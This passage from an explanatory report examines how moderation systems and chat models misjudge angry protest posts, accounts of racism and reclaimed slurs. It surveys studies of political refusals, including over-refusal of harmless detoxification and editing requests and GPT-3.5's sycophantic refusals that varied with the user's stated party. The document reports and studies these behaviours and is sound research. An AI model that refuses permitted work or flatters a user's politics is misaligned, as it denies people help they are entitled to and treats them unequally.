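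The figures for neutral mentions have another weakness. The two readers who sorted the texts could see which words had driven each score and used this information to choose a category, so their judgments can't serve as an independent check on the word analysis. They agreed reasonably well when they coded the same texts separately, with a kappa of 0.61.

### Angry posts and accounts of racism

The city hall post calls council members "damn cowards". On HateXplain, "coward" was among the five words that contributed most to false alarms for both Amazon's service and Perspective API, and "traitor" was among the top five for OpenAI's. A council is not a protected group, so the post would belong in the table's row for profanity or the row for abuse of other targets, which accounts for 2% to 9% of the false alarms.

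Whether flagging such a post is a mistake depends on the platform's policy. Hartmann and colleagues counted it as a mistake because they were testing for hate speech, but a high score would be correct under Perspective's broader definition of toxicity.

None of the four datasets focuses on protest, and the audit didn't compare calm and angry versions of the same political message. It also covered only English. The paper cites tests in other languages, including one on standard and dialectal Arabic tweets, and says that moderation algorithms often do worse outside English. That is a reason to expect more errors on protest posts in Arabic dialects, but those errors could be false alarms or missed threats.

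The evidence is more direct for another kind of political speech, people's descriptions of racism they have experienced. In a field study of posts on a neighbourhood-based platform, five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged these descriptions as toxic. The algorithms came from major online platforms and included the latest language models at the time. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts.

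The sentence swaps suggest that word matching may be one reason, because a person who describes racism usually has to mention race and may quote the insult. But the human users' behaviour shows that the problem goes beyond word matching. If a developer trained a filter on users' reports, or on labels from people who react as those users did, it could learn to suppress accounts of racism even if it interpreted every word correctly. The problem affected several kinds of algorithm, so it probably doesn't require preference training.

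In follow-up experiments, Black Americans who merely witnessed this kind of suppression thought worse of the community and their place in it. Reframing the platform's guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence such posts. This supports the earlier suggestion that vague instructions are part of the problem, since clearer ones changed behaviour without changing who was judging. However, the participants were moderating posts, not choosing between a chatbot's responses.

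### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or closeness, and the rest used it derogatorily.

The systems produce different kinds of output, so Chance and Chang had to convert some of them into a verdict of "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

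| System | Preference training | What counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | None documented | Identity-attack score of 0.7 or more |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Guard model, trained on labelled texts | Any "unsafe" verdict |
| WildGuard | Guard model, trained on labelled texts | A "harmful request" verdict |
| ShieldGemma | Not stated | More than 50% probability of violating a hate speech policy |
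| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | Not stated | The system's own answer |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat | Not stated, but usual for chat models | The model's own answer |

Overall agreement with the community labels was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. It was worst for the n-word, where every system except Llama 3 (kappa 0.04) agreed with the community less often than chance would predict. Agreement was highest for the b-word, and slightly positive or negative for the f-word depending on the model family. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one.

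Neither the guard models nor the chat models were consistently better. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, the chat model it is built on, while GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and LlamaGuard 3 and Llama 3 were almost tied. If preference training made models much worse at recognising reclaimed slurs, the chat models should have done worse as a group. But the two groups differ in their instructions and outputs, and those differences could easily hide a smaller effect.

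The differences between slurs may partly reflect where the posts came from. Of the b-word posts, 65 came from DynaHate, a dataset created to improve hate speech detection, and 28 came from Twitter. The f-word posts included 32 from DynaHate and 66 from Twitter, and the n-word posts included 44 and 52. A fair comparison of the slurs would need posts from the same sources, though Chance and Chang's worry that the systems serve Black users worst is reasonable.

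### Problems with the scoring

Treating an "unsafe" verdict as a "derogatory" one may overstate how poorly the guard models interpret reclaimed slurs. A guard could correctly interpret a slur as friendly and still flag the post for sexual content or a threat, although the user could lose the post either way. Such flags were probably uncommon for LlamaGuard 3, which gave hate as the reason in the great majority of cases. WildGuard gives no reason, and its developers designed it mainly to judge requests to a chatbot, not free-standing posts.

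The conversion can also mark a guard wrong for correctly allowing a post under its policy. For example, members of a group sometimes insult one another with the group's own slur, and the labellers could call this derogatory even though it isn't hate speech. Omni-Moderation gave many of the derogatory b-word posts a hate score near zero, and some of those scores may have been correct.

A post doesn't show who wrote it. The labellers answered a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group", while the basic prompt gave the models no information about the author. The same sentence can be affectionate from one person and threatening from another, so a model that treated the author as an outsider might reach a different verdict without misreading the text. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from asking people and models different questions. Real moderation systems often lack this information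 too, so the test is realistic, but it isn't a pure measure of understanding.

### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang also tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. Because they added both at once, their results don't show the effect of either one alone. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed outputs that the prompt could not change.

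With the basic prompt, the models cited details such as emoji, hashtags or playful language to explain their verdicts. With the longer prompt, which included definitions, they mostly repeated the prompt's vocabulary, including "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion", whichever verdict they gave. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations for calling an n-word post derogatory.

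Gemma 2's verdicts improved for all three slurs, with more errors corrected than introduced. GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation improved overall, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change the explanations more than the decisions, but the two changes can't be measured on a common scale, and a model that receives a definition will naturally use its words in its explanation. It is also unclear what produced Omni-Moderation's explanations, since the paper elsewhere describes that system as returning numerical scores.

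For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added to its policy a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts that a system identifies with the share of its "reclaimed" verdicts that are right. A system that called every post reclaimed would score about 0.74. The added statement lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it helped slightly to separate them. But for the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Much of the improvement in F1 came from flagging fewer posts overall, including abusive ones.

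Systems also differ in how much weight they give to slurs. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems using 1.3 million generated sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in a sentence that called the group "great people". Other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment, and GPT-4o and Perspective API were the most measured. Anthropic and OpenAI both use preference training for chat models, so preference training alone can't explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. Flagging a positive sentence that contains a slur isn't clearly a mistake, since an outsider who praises a group with a slur may still offend its members.

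### More aligned and less aligned models

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that more heavily aligned models detected hate speech with a strict accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 64.1% for "uncensored" models, which have minimal safety alignment. This is some evidence against the idea that safety training makes models worse at judging speech. All the models had serious trouble with irony, and accuracy differed considerably between the groups that the speech targeted.

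The aligned models' lead over the uncensored ones shrank from 14.6 percentage points in the preprint, *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025), to 4.9 in the published version. The aligned models scored 78.7% in the preprint, and the uncensored models scored 64.1% in both versions. Selvaganapathy and Nasim now attribute the difference to the models as deployed, not to safety alignment in isolation. Alignment can also include instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training.

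Higher accuracy does not imply fewer false alarms. In a hypothetical test with 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts, an aligned model that catches 90 of the hateful posts and passes 48 of the harmless ones is 69% accurate. An uncensored model that catches 60 and passes 68 is 64% accurate. The aligned model is more accurate but wrongly flags 52 harmless posts, compared with 32 for the uncensored model. The published accuracy figures are compatible with aligned models wrongly flagging either more or fewer harmless posts than uncensored ones.

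Two older studies report opposite errors. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that Llama 2 7B chat and Mixtral 8x7B were oversensitive in tests of implicit hate, labelling harmless speech as hateful. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) argues that alignment made models less able to detect obvious racial slurs. Both could be true, since a model can overreact to a sensitive topic and also avoid engaging with a slur. But the second study infers that alignment was the cause, and neither study shows the effect of preference training alone.

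When Selvaganapathy and Nasim told models to adopt a political persona, it readily changed the judgments of uncensored models but had less influence on aligned ones. Personas may have only a modest effect in practice. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), personas left overall accuracy almost unchanged and often moved the share of texts labelled hateful by only a few percentage points, although the shifts were consistent across models. Resistance to personas protects a moderation system from an operator who wants it to favour one party, but it could be a drawback if it also made the system less responsive when a community explains how its members use a slur.

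## Tests of which political requests chat models refuse

A moderation service acts on a post after someone has written it, while a chat model can refuse to help with the writing. If a user asks a model to shorten the city hall post and it responds "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the user can't tell why. The model may have mistaken ordinary protest for incitement, its developer may have trained it to avoid political persuasion, or a government may require the developer to prevent it from discussing certain subjects.

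### Three reasons for the same refusal

Researchers can tell these reasons apart only by varying the request and looking at the pattern of refusals.

| Reason for refusing | Pattern to expect | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken judgment of harm | Refusals follow alarming words or group names, whatever the politics | Rewording or translating the request removes the refusal |
| Policy of political neutrality | The model declines to persuade for any side but still answers factual questions | A published rule, a system prompt or a training document that matches the refusals |
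| Censorship required by a government | The model refuses a request about one government but answers the same request about another | A law or official order, and different behaviour in models from other countries |

The reasons for a refusal can overlap. A model may apply a reasonable neutrality rule to a case that the rule was never meant to cover, so the refusal comes from both policy and error. Companies also write their policies under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic drew attention to its political neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A company that adopts a policy in this climate isn't choosing entirely freely, even though no one has ordered it to.

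### Requests to take the hate out of a text

A forum moderator might ask a chat model to rewrite an abusive comment without the abuse. A refusal is probably a mistake, because the request is harmless even though the comment is hateful. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine chat models to detoxify about 47,000 toxic texts from three English datasets while preserving each text's meaning. They used no system prompt.

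Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32% and depended at least as much on the texts as on the model. Of the nine models, Mixtral had the lowest rate on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on HateXplain (32.5%), the collection of short, explicit posts from the moderation audit. Im and colleagues suggest that the models overestimated the harm in HateXplain because its posts name many social groups.

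They then divided each category's share of the refusals by its share of all the texts. A ratio above 1 means the models refused texts in that category more often than average.

| Group mentioned in the hateful text | Average ratio across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Class, culture, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity | 1.16 to 1.30 |
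| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

If a model refused 10% of the texts overall, these ratios would imply that it refused about 14% of those about political ideology and 8% of those about gender, a noticeable but not enormous difference. Nationality and religion have higher ratios than politics, which fits a general sensitivity to certain group names better than a policy of avoiding politics.

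The texts that the models refused also tended to score higher for toxicity than the rest. If attacks on political groups were more toxic than attacks on women in these datasets, toxicity alone could produce some of the gap in refusals. Comparing refusals among texts with similar toxicity scores would separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of the group attacked.

To reduce refusals, Im and colleagues translated HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. A deliberate rule about the subject should apply in both languages, so the drop suggests that the model misjudges some posts because of their English wording. However, the translation may have softened some posts, and Im and colleagues think the low refusal rate in Chinese reflects weaker sensitivity to harm rather than better understanding.

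Five of the smaller models were also tested in other languages. Political ideology was among the most over-represented categories in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean, while race and ethnicity came first in German. The texts came from different datasets, so these differences may reflect what people had posted as well as how the models handle each language.

Im and colleagues counted a response as a refusal even if the model rewrote the comment but added a lecture about respect, so their 32% refusal rate is not comparable with a rate of full refusals on XSTest. They used another language model, Phi-4, to identify refusals. In a check of 200 outputs, human annotators agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.88), and their agreement with Phi-4 was moderate to strong.

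Im and colleagues also conclude that swearing mattered less than toxicity, because only about 20% to 60% of the refused texts contained a swear word, depending on the dataset. Those figures mean little without the share of all the texts that contained one. The moderation audit's breakdown of false alarms has the same problem.

One of the three datasets is the Twitter collection in which Sap and colleagues found that raters' "offensive" labels correlated with African American English (AAE). Some of the texts the models had to detoxify were therefore probably in AAE, but Im and colleagues did not compare results by dialect. Their test could also miss a failure, because a model that "detoxified" a friendly AAE tweet by rewriting it in Standard American English would count as having succeeded.

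### Prompts made from censored posts

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish safety refusals from political censorship. Half of their 3,600 prompts came from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, either at a government's request or for breaking the platform's rules. The other half came from a public list of questions likely to trigger censorship in China, on subjects such as the Hong Kong protests and Tibetan independence. They used a language model to rewrite the tweets as explicit requests and to adapt the questions about China to other countries, including the United States, France and Israel.

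GPT-4o sorted the responses of seven models into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical output). In a second test, the researchers replaced each prompt with a mild question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics.

| Model | Full prompt: complete refusal | Full prompt: partial refusal | Topic question: complete refusal | Topic question: partial refusal |
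|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 10.8% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama 70B version) | 25.8% | 22.2% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 20.2% | 7.0% | 24.1% |
| OLMo 7B | 19.1% | 9.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% |

The high rates in the first column don't measure over-refusal. Yadav and colleagues wrote the prompts to trigger safety measures, and some of the original tweets may have contained real threats or hatred. Without a separate judgment of which requests were harmless, the number of mistaken refusals is unknown.

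The second test removes the possible harm by asking models only to discuss a topic, but agreeing to discuss a protest movement is much easier than writing something on its behalf. Yadav and colleagues count any complete refusal of the topic question as censorship, although a clumsy safety filter could produce the same response. They did not trace any refusal to a law or a government's instructions.

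Their conclusion that Llama 3.1 8B censors is particularly weak. They report a censorship rate of 26.7%, but this excludes the 87% of its responses to the topic questions that were failures. Only 3.5% of all its responses were complete refusals.

DeepSeek made its model by training Llama 3.3 70B on the outputs of its own, larger R1, a process that could have passed on a Chinese developer's restrictions. The DeepSeek model completely refused the topic question about 12 times as often as Llama 3.3 70B, but the rates were similar when partial refusals are included, at 18% for the DeepSeek model and 21% for Llama. To detect such restrictions, researchers would need to compare both models on questions about China and on matching questions about other countries.

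Yadav and colleagues compared countries across all seven models, which complied most often with requests about the United States and France and refused most often when the subject was China or Russia. The models behaved broadly alike, which suggests that Chinese law is not the main cause, since it should produce this pattern in Chinese models but not American ones. In one example, though, Qwen refused a question about China and answered its French counterpart. The language model that rewrote the questions may have made some countries' versions harsher than others, which could contribute to the overall pattern.

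In the last test, the researchers altered two of the models so they could no longer use information about whether a prompt was political. With failures excluded, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. The odds of refusal fell nearly tenfold for Llama and about 2.6-fold for OLMo.

This is fairly direct evidence that political context contributed to Llama's refusals. It doesn't show why, since a model could associate politics with danger because of its safety examples, a policy or its pretraining. The alteration may also have weakened Llama's ability to refuse requests of any kind, which could explain part of the fall in refusals. The same procedure made the guard model LlamaGuard 3 stop working altogether. Harmful requests with no political content would be a useful control. If the altered Llama still refused those, its ability to refuse would be intact.

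### When the user's politics changed the answer

In 2024, ChatGPT's free model responded differently to the same requests from Republicans and Democrats, though a neutral policy should treat them alike. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write short introductions for imaginary users, then placed one before each sensitive request. Some requests were political, such as "How can we dismantle public healthcare?" or a request to argue for nationalising major industries. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response did what the user had asked.

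| Request | Refused to conservative users | Refused to liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

The model was more willing to argue for a position that the user probably already held. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's views. Shapira and colleagues traced that tendency to preference data. Raters who reward agreement could produce it, but GPT-3.5's training is private and OpenAI might have used a separate filter, so the experiment can't identify the cause. The pattern does count against two simpler explanations, the harmfulness of the request and a rule of neutrality, because neither would change with the user's party.

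The refusal rates are high because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some but not all of 22 trial users. This is a good way to test whether refusals depend on the user, but it excludes every request that the model always answered. Users' stated politics made no significant difference to refusals of requests for prohibited information, such as how to cheat on a test.

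Li and colleagues also looked at imaginary users who did not state a party, comparing the model's pattern of refusals for each group with its patterns for declared conservatives and declared liberals. Refusals to Black, female and younger users looked more like refusals to liberals, and those to White, male and older users looked more like refusals to conservatives. The model also tended to treat imaginary football fans more like conservatives when their team's real supporters were more conservative. The correlation was 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

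Politics does not fully explain the football results. Los Angeles Chargers fans got the most refusals for every kind of request, including 10% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans for left-leaning requests. Each team's fans were represented by only five introductions, all written by GPT-3.5, so an odd phrase in one could affect the team's result.

The earlier experiments with stated race and profession found that some newer models also respond differently depending on what users reveal about themselves. Those experiments did not vary political party, so they show that the general weakness persists in models newer than GPT-3.5, but not whether its political pattern does. Li and colleagues did not vary dialect, but they note that doing so would be a more natural test and could reveal stronger or weaker effects. If GPT-3.5 treated a stated Black identity as a sign of liberal politics, it might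 have treated AAE the same way.

### What developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025 that covered refusals. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic had a neutral question, two with a mild liberal or conservative slant and two in emotionally charged language. One charged question began, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

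GPT-5 graded the responses from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI says unjustified refusals are rare but gives no separate rate.

This test provides the most direct evidence on angry political language. Charged questions produced more bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. But across the test, the models showed bias mostly by giving opinions, answering one-sidedly and amplifying the user's anger, and less often by refusing to help.

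The charged questions differ from the milder ones in content as well as tone. The question about invasion asks why the country doesn't use its military at the border, while the mildly conservative question asks about the costs of an open border. All of OpenAI's examples are also questions, and a model that will discuss a protest calmly might still decline to edit a protester's post.

OpenAI counts a refusal as a fault only if the Model Spec, its written guidance for models, gives no valid justification for it. The test can therefore detect departures from the company's policy, but it can't be used to judge whether the policy itself is too cautious.

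OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, nearly 10% of political responses could show signs of bias and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports refusal rates. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing sides. The nine task types included arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes, so the test is closer than OpenAI's to asking for a political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in a pair were equally helpful and whether the tested model had refused.

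| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not given in the text |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not given in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

A total refusal rate does not show whether a model refuses one side more than the other. If all of Opus 4.1's refusals had been of requests from one side, it would have refused 10% of that side's requests and none of the other's. Its high score for even-handedness makes this unlikely, because a pair in which the model refuses only one request should score badly. But a model that refused both sides equally could look fair while helping neither, so both measures are needed.

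The choice of grader also affects how many refusals are counted. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs in a subsample, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 rated a pair as even-handed although one response, while polite, did not engage with the request. A grader could make the same mistake when a model writes a courteous letter to the council instead of the angry post the user wanted.

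The models ran under different conditions, since Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic reports that system prompts can noticeably change the results. The company has continued to test for this kind of bias, and its June 2026 safety report for a new model has separate sections on political even-handedness and election integrity.

### From rules towards values

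Developers' written policies also change, sometimes in favour of answering. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* embraced "intellectual freedom" and described a version meant to cover every reason the company wanted its models to refuse. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, that version stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

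The same version kept some political limits. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a rule against targeted manipulation of political views. The city hall post is a general appeal to residents, so a model could edit it under a sensible reading of the rule. A model that had learned only to associate the rule with political persuasion might still refuse.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of its detailed guidance on style but still requires models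 to respect firm safety boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The values could conflict in the case of the city hall post. Faithfulness to the user's intent and human agency, which OpenAI describes as helping people to choose and act for themselves, both favour a shorter post that is just as angry. But care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and a model that applied office norms might soften the post or correct its dialect. The document leaves the model to judge whose norms are relevant, so what the model learned about this in training matters more.

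Another addition explains how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a user wants. This could reduce mistaken refusals, since a model that knows the user is a community organiser has less reason to suspect a threat. This history also gives the model the kind of personal information that changed GPT-3.5's refusals.

It is too early to measure the effect of OpenAI's updated Model Spec. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new version and that the company is exploring new training methods. A refusal by one of those models therefore can't be attributed to the new text.

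### Where the refusals could come from

None of these tests compares a model's political refusals before and after preference training. Im and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of training as a whole, because they used no system prompt and mostly tested open models, which researchers can run without a company's added filters. But their results still combine the effects of pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. The leftward lean of some reward models, described earlier, doesn't show how preference training affects political refusals either, because it was found in scores for statements, not refusals.

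Anthropic combines a written policy with preference-style training. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for responses that fit written character traits. One trait begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", and also covers rhetoric that could "sow division". If Claude declined to shorten the city hall post, this trait could be the reason. The refusal would then come from a reward, as in the worked example, but recruiting different raters would not remove it. Anthropic would have to change the trait or how the training applied it.

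A system prompt or separate filter is easier to rule out as the cause of a refusal in an open model, because a tester can remove it and repeat the request. To distinguish between the remaining explanations, testers would need to compare the base model, the instruction-tuned version and the final version, as Ryan and colleagues did. OLMo would be a good candidate, because its developer, Ai2, has released versions from before and after preference training.

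The wording of the requests would need to change too.

| Test | Text the models received | Angry wording | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | Real toxic posts | Common, but mixed with hate | Probably some AAE, not compared |
| Yadav and colleagues | Requests rewritten by a language model | Not compared | Not compared |
| Li and colleagues | Requests and introductions written by language models | Not compared | Not compared |
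| OpenAI | Questions written for the test | In two of every five questions | Not compared |
| Anthropic | Paired requests for essays, arguments and other tasks | Not compared | Not compared |

Yadav and colleagues started with real political posts, but their rewriting removed the writers' own language. A more direct test would keep that language and apply the calm-and-angry pairing suggested earlier to requests for help. People who had written angry but harmless protest posts in AAE or SAE would write calm versions in the same dialect. Researchers would ask every version of a model to shorten all the posts, and would count softened or "corrected" posts separately from refusals. If the final version refused the angry posts more often than the calm ones, and the instruction-tuned version did not, preference training would be the likely cause. A wider gap for AAE would show that the writer's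 dialect made the problem worse.
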